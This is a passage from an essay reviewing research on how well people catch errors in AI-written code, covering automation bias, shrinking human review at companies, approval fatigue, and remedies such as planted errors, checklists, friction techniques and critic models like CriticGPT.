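People fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half of the session, up from 28% in the first. By then they had seen the results of their first three tasks, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. People were no more likely to do extra checking, but they more often recognised what was wrong. They may have learned to expect defects, or they may have become better at the tasks. Each task had a different defect, so they could not just look for the previous one again.

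A visible failure may make people more careful, but a single correct task afterward may undo much of that effect. When a silent defect came right after a task with failed checks, people fixed it 12 times out of 24. With one correct task in between, they fixed it once out of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. People in the flight simulation did not become less watchful as quickly when their computer's reliability kept changing.

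Half of the code that passed the checks in this experiment was wrong, a much higher share than most programmers would tolerate from an agent. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so they might do worse in ordinary work. But one participant said they felt the tasks were unimportant and would check more carefully if the stakes were high.

### When the reader can't follow the code

A beginner can fail before even considering whether to be suspicious of the code. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 students in their first programming course. The students read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read code written by Code Llama, a programming model, and predicted what that code would actually return. The researchers warned them that the two answers might differ.

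In one problem, the function should reverse the letters of each word and sort the results, so "dog" and "cat" become "god" and "tac". One faulty version reverses the words again after sorting them, so it returns "dog" and "cat". A student who trusts the description, or who stops reading after the sorting step, will wrongly answer that the code returns "god" and "tac".

The students succeeded on 32.5% of 160 tasks. Zi and colleagues attribute this partly to unfamiliar Python syntax, difficulties for non-native English speakers and automation bias. The experiment measured whether students understood the code, not whether they would flag a bug, but someone who can't say what code returns can hardly judge whether it is correct.

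Code Llama writes in a more advanced style than a first-year student would, which may explain the complaint in the paper's title. But these students might have found a professional's code just as hard, which Zi and colleagues did not test.

### Would people be warier of a colleague?

Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025) describes a small experiment comparing human and AI programming partners. Of 19 students with programming experience, 12 worked in pairs and seven worked with GitHub Copilot. The students using Copilot were more likely to accept suggestions without critically evaluating them, while the human pairs asked each other more critical questions.

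Sven Apel, who led the work, attributes this to complacency. It may also reflect how people express doubt, since they usually tell a partner when they doubt an idea but can silently check or delete Copilot's code. Partners can also discuss a plan before writing any code, whereas Copilot offers code. The experiment had six pairs and seven individuals, so it can't separate these explanations. It also measured how people treated suggestions, not how many errors they missed.

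A cleaner test would give everyone the same faulty code, and tell half of them that a colleague wrote it and the other half that an AI system did. None of these experiments did this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from a company that labels AI-written changes. It compared labelled and unlabelled changes by the same programmers in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. Reviewers were no less likely to look at the labelled changes, and they wrote about 9% more comments on them. The labelled changes also took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval and merging.

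Trust doesn't seem to have led people to approve AI code with little scrutiny. But the labelled changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture, and more comments don't necessarily mean more bugs found.

### Faster writing, slower understanding

Checking can use up some of the time that an AI system saves. He and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI tools. METR's developers worked on mature code, so He and colleagues compare the result with their own finding that AI brought large gains in newer projects and little or none in old ones. The trial used tools from early 2025. It measured speed, so it doesn't show whether developers who knew a project well caught more of the AI system's errors.

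AI help can also add to the workload it is meant to reduce. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people had a harder time understanding Java code with an AI assistant than without one, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper's explanation is that, besides understanding the code, they had to manage the conversation and compare the assistant's output with their own understanding.

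People who knew Java better read more efficiently when they worked alone, but using the assistant added no less to their workload than to other people's. So familiarity with a language may speed up reading without making it easier to check what an AI system says about the code. But a higher workload doesn't by itself mean more missed errors, and the assistant in this experiment was meant to help people understand code, not to write it.

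### A company that wrote three times as much code

Reviewers' workload can also grow because there is more code to review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI tools to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues followed 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, output per person had nearly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label.

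The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, partly because it had more developers at work. The number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The type of review changed as well:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
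| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

If the earlier shares are typical of early 2025, then for every 100 pull requests at that time, people commented on 39 and left 61 without a comment. A year later, there were 310 pull requests in the same amount of time, and people commented on about 65 and left 245 without a comment. So people commented on more pull requests in total, but many more went through without a comment. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their monthly approvals without comment roughly doubled.

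That pattern looks like a limit on how much careful reviewing a person will do, though we can't tell from the records whether the limit is attention, time or interest. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have either not read it or read it closely and found nothing wrong.

### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

Despite this, the company did not seem to be shipping more bad code. The share of pull requests that got merged stayed about the same, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

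The merge rate can't show whether reviewers were catching errors, because reviewers help decide what gets merged. If they become more lenient, faulty changes get merged and the rate stays high.

Reverts happen later, so they are more informative, but they depend on more than review. Write p for the share of changes with a serious defect, h for the share of those defects that reviewers catch, and r for the share of the rest that someone later notices and undoes. Then

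revert rate = p × (1 − h) × r

Several combinations give the same answer, as these invented figures show:

| | Changes with a defect | Caught in review | Defects that get through | Share of those reverted | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 60% | 4% | 25% | 1% |
| Worse review, better code | 6.7% | 40% | 4% | 25% | 1% |
| Worse review, fewer defects undone | 10% | 40% | 6% | 16.7% | 1% |

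Code could have improved because the models did, or because developers gave the AI tools safer work. The share of defects that lead to a revert could have fallen because writing a quick fix had become easier than removing a change, or because fewer people knew the code well enough to notice a problem. Some defects, such as a security hole that nobody has yet exploited, might not lead to a revert for years.

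The number of defects can also grow while the defect rate stays steady. If 4% of changes let a defect through, 1,000 changes produce 40 defects and 3,100 produce 124. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times.

The records are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they are much weaker evidence about how well people detect errors. By the end of the period covered, automated reviewers checked more changes than people did, so software could have been catching errors that people missed. Measuring human detection would require planting known errors in some of the changes or having an independent team recheck a random sample.

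### Does anyone look at all?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public projects, people merged more than half of agent-written pull requests without any human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the figure had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

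If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones; otherwise they get less. The developer did not write the code, so they may notice slips that its author would miss. But they did write the request, and may forget to check for an edge case that they forgot to mention.

Agarwal and colleagues note that Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true, because projects might start requiring someone to look at every agent-written change while reviewers become less thorough.

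*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and developers working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the others. Longer changes could explain part of the drop, since a reviewer may have no more to say about 200 lines of routine code than about 50. The drop in pull requests with no sign of AI use also suggests that something besides the use of AI in a particular change affected review, although some of these pull requests may have used AI without leaving a trace.

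*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI in the projects it examined were closed without an explicit review. When people wrote code unaided, newcomers to a project waited longer for approval than its main developers did. With AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster than the main developers, and with less scrutiny. This may be because newcomers were making smaller, safer changes. If not, reviewers gave the least scrutiny to changes by the people least likely to notice that the AI had misunderstood the project.

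### How developers decide what to skip

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week. The developers seldom watched an agent while it worked and mostly reviewed its output afterwards.

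How closely developers read the code depended on what it was for. One approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on that developer to know how it behaved. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, which is sensible because an error in a prototype does little harm. Checking can also take more work as a task goes on. Whenever an agent fixes one problem, it may change something elsewhere, so the developer has to read everything again.

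To save time, many developers read the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Others skimmed function names or the agent's summary of its changes. Several relied on test results, and one argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were good enough, but that people must then take full responsibility for the tests. That is demanding, given that the programmers in Kaufman's experiment accepted about half of the incorrect assertions. In Dissanayake's study, too, the checks had passed for every silent defect that participants missed.

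Agents that ask for permission as they work also tempt people to skip checking. Mitchell and colleagues call it *approval fatigue* when people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. A high approval rate alone does not show approval fatigue. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A careful user who refuses 16 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones approves 97.4% of the total. A user who reads only half the requests, equally carefully, and approves the rest unread has an approval rate of 98.7%. The rates are similar, but the second user approves 12 harmful requests instead of four.

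The developers in Dhanorkar's study also described trusting agents more when working with something unfamiliar. One said they usually had to trust the model about a library they didn't know. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". A third gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but two models can make the same mistake, as the doctors in Madrid and their assistant often did.

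A developer who accepts an agent's use of a library because they can't judge the library will miss errors there, even with plenty of time and little to remember. On the attention account, reviewers miss such errors because of load. If a study found only that reviewers miss more errors in unfamiliar code, either explanation could be correct.

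## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

A remedy helps only if it addresses why the reviewer missed the error. A course on an unfamiliar library, for example, won't help a programmer who approves changes without reading them. A remedy may also help reviewers catch more errors simply by making them flag more of everything, so false alarms matter too.

### Practice with a machine's failures

If people check too little because a machine has always been right, seeing it fail should help more than being told that it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this with engineering students supervising a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, a computer aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs,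 which each stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two side tasks.

The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults during training. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

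| What students did in the test | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

Students who had practiced were much better at catching the first missed alarm than those who had only heard a warning. By the second missed alarm, the warned students had also experienced a real failure, and they did almost as well as those who had practiced.

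The benefit did not extend to a new kind of failure. Students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the instruments more often while everything seemed normal (19 clicks a minute compared with 14), but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which the aid gave some people wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but did not check more when there was no alarm.

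The analysis included only 23 students, so the equal rates of accepting the wrong diagnosis are weak evidence that practice had no effect on it. The opposite results of the two experiments are more convincing. People seem to learn how far to trust each function of a machine separately, so Bahner and colleagues recommend training that includes failures of every function. A programmer who has learned to expect invented library functions from a coding agent may be no more careful about unhandled edge cases.

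The benefit of having seen an aid fail can last when the later failure is of the same kind. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used a similar simulation with 88 students, and the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the 44 students who had also met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, 2 accepted the final one, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The number of correct diagnoses just before the final failure, 5 or 20, made no reliable difference. In Dissanayake's coding experiment, by contrast, the benefit of a visible failure seemed to disappear after one correct task, perhaps because each task had a different defect.

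These results show that experiencing automation failures can make automation bias much less common, though it does not eliminate it. This qualifies the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent the bias.

Making people look at the evidence is not always enough for them to catch an error. Of the 11 students in Reichenbach's experiment who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, and four of those five seem to have taken in little of what they saw. Requiring reviewers to open every file could fail in the same way.

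Both experiments measured how often students accepted wrong diagnoses, but not how often they rejected correct ones. So we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from a general distrust of the aid.

### Planting errors in everyday work

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and training reviewers doesn't change how often errors appear. An employer can make errors more common by planting some. For example, airport scanner software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it.

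Take again a reviewer with a d' of 1.9 who always uses the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes, and who now has 1,000 changes to review, of which 10 contain a real error. If a manager adds 100 more changes with planted errors, prevalence rises from 1% to 10%, and the reviewer should become readier to flag things:

| | Real errors caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990 correct changes) |
|---|---|---|
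| No planted errors | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 planted errors | 4.2 | 17 |

The reviewer catches six times as many real errors without becoming any better at telling good changes from bad. However, the reviewer has 100 more changes to read, and the team has to deal with about 17 more false alarms. This extra work is worthwhile if the errors are security holes, but a nuisance if they are misspelled variable names.

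The calculation assumes that reviewers adjust fully to the new odds, which real people may not do. The effect is in the same direction as in the experiments on false premises, where people caught more of the false premises when these were more common. Feedback also matters, because a reviewer who misses most of the planted errors and is never told will go on believing that errors are rare.

Planted errors also let a manager measure what share of errors reviewers catch, but only for errors like the planted ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study of AI reviewers at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. These bugs were harder to spot and more serious, on average, than the bugs people had found in ChatGPT's unaltered code, partly because the second set left out any bugs people had missed. A manager who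 planted bugs this subtle could underestimate how many ordinary bugs reviewers catch, and one who planted obvious bugs could overestimate it.

If practice helps mainly with the kinds of failure people have seen before, planted errors should also cover many kinds. Otherwise reviewers may get very good at finding the kind the manager plants most often.

### A request, a checklist or a set route

Some reviewers know about a type of defect but don't look for it, and the simplest remedy is to ask them to. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them experienced developers, review a code change with two security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak method of encryption. Some participants received no special instructions. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security, and some of them also had to work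 through a security checklist.

The one-sentence request to consider security alone made reviewers eight times as likely to detect the flaws. If that figure refers to probability, as the abstract says, at most one reviewer in eight can have found them without the request. The checklist added no significant benefit, even when the researchers shortened it to suit the code change and its flaws. Reviewers therefore seem to have missed the flaws mostly because they were not thinking about security.

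This experiment's two research questions were about detecting vulnerabilities, so we can't tell from its main result whether the request led people to flag more harmless code or to overlook other kinds of bug. Older research on checklists is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study by Oladele and Adedayo in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. Other experiments they cite found no reliable difference in the number of defects detected.

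A checklist might also help by reducing what reviewers have to remember. To test this, Wurzel Gonçalves and her team asked 70 developers to review one simple code change and two complex ones, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. Some had an ordinary checklist, some had a guided one that led them through what to check, where and when, and the rest had neither.

The guided checklist helped with the simple change. Gonçalves told Horizons that for complex code it "limits the individual approach", and reviewers did better when they could work in their own way with the ordinary checklist. But the ordinary checklist clearly helped with only one of the two complex changes, and overall the team found no strong relationship between guidance and performance. Most of the developers seldom reviewed code, and they found few defects whichever aid they had, so differences between the aids would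 have been hard to detect.

Developers with a higher cognitive load found more defects, the opposite of what the team had expected. Perhaps the measure partly reflected how hard people were trying, since a developer who skims a change has little to keep in mind and finds few defects. If so, making a review feel easier could do harm. Similarly, the doctors in Biro's study felt that AI drafts had lightened their work, but they missed most of the errors.

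Even a good checklist doesn't fully solve the memory problem. It can remind a reviewer to check the order of the values in a call, but the reviewer still has to find out which order the method expects.

### Dividing or reordering the work

Baum's reviewers found a larger share of the defects in a small change than in large ones, so dividing large changes into smaller pieces might help. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* tested one way of doing this with 28 developers and students. They reviewed about 100 changed lines in a computer game, some adding a new feature and the rest reorganising existing code. Half received all the changes as one pull request, and half received the feature and the reorganisation separately. The researchers had planted three defects.

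People who reviewed the parts separately raised fewer false alarms, but the paper does not claim that they found more defects. Both groups had the same amount of code to read, so the experiment shows the effect of letting reviewers consider one purpose at a time, not whether someone who reviews 100 lines today and 100 tomorrow will catch more than someone who reads all 200 at once.

Teams can also change the order in which reviewers read. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which some reviewers read the tests before the code. They found more defects in the tests than the other reviewers did, and the same share of defects in the code. This order could help developers who rely on an agent's tests, since a faulty test can hide a faulty program. The result also fits Fregnan's finding that a file gets more attention when it comes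 first.

The evidence that breaks help is stronger in research on long watches, such as Mackworth's, than in research on code. Tiredness did not seem to explain why Baum's reviewers missed the swapped values. A break might help a reviewer at the end of a long day, but it can't help much if the reviewer has decided to stop reading partway through a change.

### Making people think before they use the code

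Another approach is to make it harder to accept AI output without thinking. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, call the extra effort "friction". They recruited 82 students from a programming course. Before most of them could use AI-written code, they had to retype it, put its scrambled lines in order, predict the values of its variables, or find errors that the AI system had added by design, depending on their group. In a version called Lead-and-Reveal, the program showed each line only after students had answered questions about what that step should do. A comparison group could use the code straight away.

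After four practice tasks, everyone wrote two similar programs without AI. The comparison group scored an average of 31.5 and the Lead-and-Reveal group 58.3. That is a large gap, but each group had only 10 or 11 students and scores varied greatly within groups, so the difference was not statistically significant. The cost in time was clearer:

| Technique | Average completion time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
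| Use the code straight away | 9.9 minutes | – |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 15.2 minutes | 53% |
| Retype the code | 17.2 minutes | 73% |
| Reorder scrambled lines | 17.6 minutes | 77% |

The experiment measured how well students learned to write code, so it gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for catching errors. Friction might help reviewers who don't understand the code by making them work out what it should do, but it might help less with errors in the finished code. Students in the comparison group ran the finished code almost four times on average, while those who had predicted variable values or hunted for errors ran it once or less. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that these students ran it less because they had already seen it run during the exercise. In real work, though, someone who has just spent 15 minutes on a piece of code may feel too sure of it to test it again.

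People may also dislike the extra work. Students who had to find the added errors reported much more frustration than the comparison group. Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar techniques reduced over-reliance on AI advice, but people rated them less favourably. A company could not expect programmers to accept a 53% delay on every change, though that delay might be reasonable for code that handles payments or passwords.

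In a second experiment with 42 students, Lead-and-Reveal gave them a more accurate idea of their own ability without increasing their cognitive load. That could be useful in review, since many of the programmers who missed defects in Dissanayake's study were confident that they hadn't missed any. A reviewer who knows they don't understand a change can ask for help.

### A machine that criticises the code

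McAleese and colleagues tried using a second AI model to help reviewers. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to quote suspicious parts of a program and explain what was wrong with them. Programmers rated sample critiques, and the researchers trained another model to predict those ratings. They then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would rate highly.

The human reviewers were among the contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Some wrote their reviews from scratch, and others started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete.

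| Who wrote the review | Problems found | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews and attributed the poor results mainly to reviewers making fewer comments. They thought gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, such as of a particular library, mattered less, and the difficulty of the bugs mattered least. This ranking is only their impression, but people who spend 50 minutes on a short program are probably not missing bugs for lack of time.

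CriticGPT can catch more bugs by making more comments, but it then raises more false alarms, like a reviewer who adopts a lower criterion. The researchers could adjust this trade-off by favouring longer or shorter critiques. People working with CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting the researchers tried, because they raised fewer false alarms for the same coverage of bugs. The combination therefore seems to have improved sensitivity rather than just making reviewers flag more.

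People mostly contributed by deleting the critic's bad comments and added their own less often. Such a team removes many of the critic's false alarms but will usually miss whatever the critic misses.

CriticGPT also helped people find problems in answers that someone had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem in one of these answers, a second person with access to its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the gap reflects which answers people looked at again, because only the 24% figure is limited to answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

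CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 generation, so these results are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do. McAleese and colleagues also used short programs and did not test bugs that spread across many lines, which demand the most memory from human reviewers.

### When the critic makes the author's mistake

A newer critic model may have far more knowledge than CriticGPT and still share errors with the model that wrote the code. If both models have learned the same wrong rule for calculating a tax, the first will write it into a program and the critic will pass the program as correct. Similarly, the doctors in Madrid sometimes shared their assistant's mistakes.

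Zietsman (2026), who ran the tests of Claude on planted bugs described earlier, also compared four AI reviewers from three model families. Each reviewed five functions that broke a specialist rule, five times per function, without seeing the rule. The table shows how often they found the bug.

| Subject of the rule | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
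| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which diagnosis codes can come first | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digits in ships' identity numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In the fuel function, Zietsman had swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, so jets carried enough reserve fuel for 45 minutes instead of 30. In every run, Claude's output described the swapped figures as the official ones. A human reviewer who doubted the figures might have dropped the objection after reading this. Gemini found the mistake every time, so a second model from another company can sometimes help. However, no combination of the four models would have caught the error in the diagnosis codes.

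The experiment shows that several critics can lack knowledge of the same rule. It doesn't show that they would have made the same mistakes when writing the code, because Zietsman planted the bugs. It also can't show how common shared mistakes are in ordinary code, because it used only five functions designed to test the idea. No people reviewed the functions for comparison.

Automated tests based on the written rules caught all five bugs. Zietsman acknowledges that this comparison favors the tests, since their author knew where the bugs were. But a critic needs something to compare the code with. Zietsman discovered that comments in the code had stated the correct rules in an earlier round, so Claude could find the bugs by comparing the two. Writing the rules down would also help human reviewers who don't know them.

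Giving the critic more elaborate instructions is not a reliable substitute. Zietsman cites 2025 research by Jin and Chen, who found that models misjudged whether code met its requirements more often when given more complex prompts. In a 2026 follow-up that Zietsman also cites, models often rejected correct code when they had to include reasoning steps.

A human reviewer can also be much less useful as a second check if they tend to miss the same errors as the critic. Suppose a critic misses 20 of 100 errors, and a person working alone misses 50. If their misses are unrelated, the person will catch half of the critic's 20, and 10 errors will get past both. If the person misses 90% of the errors that the critic misses, they will catch only two of the 20, and 18 will get past both.

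The person might miss those 18 because they and the critic lack the same knowledge. A written specification or a specialist could help with that. Or they might assume the code is fine because the critic flagged nothing, as people in the flight simulation may have done with the green light. In that case, it would make more sense to have the person review the code before seeing the critique, or practise on cases where the critic has missed something, as Bahner's students did with missed alarms.

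## How far do the attention experiments apply to reviewing AI output?

People in the search experiments saw the same few letters thousands of times, but a reviewer seldom reads the same line of code or the same sentence twice. Practice can help reviewers only if it carries over to new examples of an error.

### From practised examples to new ones

Schneider and Fisk (1984) found that after people had practised searching for some words in a category, they also did well with words in that category they had never searched for. Gonzalez and Thomas (2008) report in *Effects of Automatic Detection on Dynamic Decision Making* that the benefit was substantial under a high workload.

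But any English speaker knows that a goat is an animal, so those participants only had to practice responding to a category they already knew. Reviewers have no such category for "a requirement that the model misread", and examples of it may have no visible features in common.

Perhaps people can practise a rule instead. In *Development and transfer of automatic processing* (1990), Kramer, Strayer and Buckley had people hold one, two or three rules in memory and compare them with items that varied in several ways. People improved even when the separate parts of an item did not always call for the same response, as long as the parts fitted consistently into a larger scheme. Their final performance depended on how consistent the combinations were. A programmer might learn to apply the rule "check anything a customer types before using it", even though the lines of code that break it look different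 each time.

Other evidence suggests that practice may carry over less widely. Kovacs and Ashby found that practice tied a response to similar-looking images rather than to the verbal rule. In Braz's experiment, many developers recognised a missing check only when it was next to a familiar pattern. Practice will probably carry over best when new examples look like the old ones or belong to a category people already know.

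### Finding a target, then deciding what to do

A reviewer who notices something odd still has to work out whether it is wrong. Gonzalez and Thomas studied a task that required both noticing and deciding. Seven students spent six days at a simulated radar screen, where they memorised one or four characters and watched for them among shapes that moved from the corners to the centre in 1.45 seconds. When they spotted a target, they pressed a key and saw four sensor readings. They were supposed to ignore the target if the two threat readings totalled 4 or less. Otherwise, they had to add the other two readings and choose guns for a total of up to 9 or missiles for a higher one. The readings were random, so the students couldn't learn a habitual answer.

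In the table, low load means one character in memory and one on the screen, and high load means four of each. The results come from the first three days.

| | Consistent mapping | Varied mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected, low load | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Targets detected, high load | 98.6% | 74.7% |
| Correct decisions, low load | 81.5% | 75.7% |
| Correct decisions, high load | 75.8% | 53.2% |

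Under varied mapping, false alarms rose slightly with load while hits fell, so the students became less sensitive, not just more cautious. Their decisions also got worse, although the decision rule was the same under both mappings. They took longer to find the targets, which may have left less time to decide. But when they also had to count odd tones on the last three days, the extra task harmed their decisions only under varied mapping. Gonzalez and Thomas conclude that easy detection probably saved attention as well as time.

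If that is right, a programmer who spots slips without effort should also reason better about the rest of the code. But it is unclear from the article whether a missed target counted as a wrong decision. If it did, people decided correctly on roughly 77% of the targets they detected under consistent mapping and 71% under varied mapping, a far smaller gap than the one in the table. The consistent condition also had people look for digits among letters or letters among digits, a distinction they had known since childhood, so the experiment can't show how much of their performance came from practice.

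### Which signs of an error keep their meaning?

Some signs in code and answers always mean an error, and others depend on what surrounds them.

| What the output contains | When it is wrong | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A call to a function with its name misspelt | Always | Notice it |
| The date 31 June | Always | Notice it |
| One entry without a "break" in a list where the others have one | Usually | Notice the gap and rule out a reason for it |
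| No check that a quantity is above zero | Only if bad values can reach this code and the specification forbids them | Read the specification and trace where the value comes from |
| Two values passed in a certain order | Only if the receiving function expects the other order | Compare two pieces of code |
| A plausible year of birth | Only if the person was born in another year | Know the year or look it up |

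Long practice could make the misspelt name and the impossible date stand out, but not the wrong year of birth, because it looks as plausible as the right one. *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes a similar case, the function with the wrong interpolation method. The code was idiomatic and its logic was sound, so reviewers had no sign of the error unless someone stated the convention it broke.

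A sign that means different things in different projects may still be reliable within one project. In 12 experiments, Schneider made the same letter a target when a diamond of Xs surrounded the display and a distractor when a square of Os did. Some people learned to detect the letter almost as if it had always been a target, but about half did not seem to develop this context-dependent skill. A programmer who works on software where order always matters might therefore learn to notice every conversion of a list to a set, though some programmers would find this much harder than others.

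Practice can also help with one step of a check even when the verdict varies. Schneider trained people to always attend to a certain item but respond to it in different ways. They learned more slowly, but once the responses stopped varying, they detected the item just as well. A reviewer could similarly get into the habit of stopping at every value that comes from a customer, then work out each time whether the code needs to check it.

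Errors are harder to find when they lie in a combination of parts that each look ordinary. When people searched for a particular combination of colour and shape, practice cut the time per item from 26 to 10 milliseconds, but they still took longer when there were more items. Many bugs are combinations of this sort, such as a function call that doesn't match the function's definition. The call and the definition may also be hundreds of lines apart, whereas the colour and shape were in the same place.

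### How long would the practice take?

After ten sessions and 840 trials with the fully consistent letter as the target, the people in Schneider and Fisk's experiment were still improving. A reviewer would need much longer to meet one type of error that often. Write n for the number of detections, m for the number of outputs reviewed per day, q for the share that contain this type of error, and s for the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and someone confirms. Then

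working days = n / (m × q × s)

Suppose a reviewer reads 40 outputs a day and one in 50 contains the error. The reviewer encounters the error 0.8 times a day on average, so 840 encounters take 1,050 working days, or more than four years, even if the reviewer catches every one.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer reads every output in full, that the error stays equally common and keeps showing the same sign, and that an encounter at work teaches as much as a laboratory trial. It also assumes that encounters days apart teach as much as encounters minutes apart. Schneider found that spacing made little difference, but he only compared searches for a letter on every second, fourth or eighth trial.

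The experiment stopped at 840, but that figure is not a threshold for automatic processing. Schneider reports that people already did clearly better than with varied mapping after about ten consistent detections, and that they usually improved substantially in fewer than 200. But they improved only with the number of targets they found. Searching for a letter and missing it made them slightly worse.

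| Detections | Days if the reviewer catches every error | Days if the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 200 | 250 | 500 |
| 840 | 1,050 | 2,100 |

So within weeks, a reviewer could start getting better at spotting a common, consistent error. If an error appears in one output in 1,000, a reviewer would need 250 working days to detect it even ten times. The people who miss the most errors would also learn the most slowly, and Schneider's impression was that a second task slowed learning too.

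Schneider suggested a way round this problem for air traffic controllers who guide planes to meet for refuelling in flight. A real meeting takes about 20 minutes, so a trainee could practise 24 in an eight-hour day. A simulator that compressed each one into ten seconds would allow 2,880. He also recommended varying the planes' headings, so that trainees would learn more than one approach, and testing trainees while they did a second task. These were proposals based on laboratory work, not the results of a training programme. A similar course for reviewers could show 840 short pieces of faulty code in seven hours, at 30 seconds each, though it would also need correct code to teach reviewers what to leave alone.

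### Does experience teach reviewers the right lessons?

During practice in the laboratory, participants heard a tone after every mistake. A reviewer who approves a faulty answer may never learn of the error, or may learn of it months later, after forgetting why the answer looked right.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying flawed intuitions, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop reliable intuitions only when their surroundings offer dependable cues and they have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, though they could not at first say how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses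 about particular cases, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

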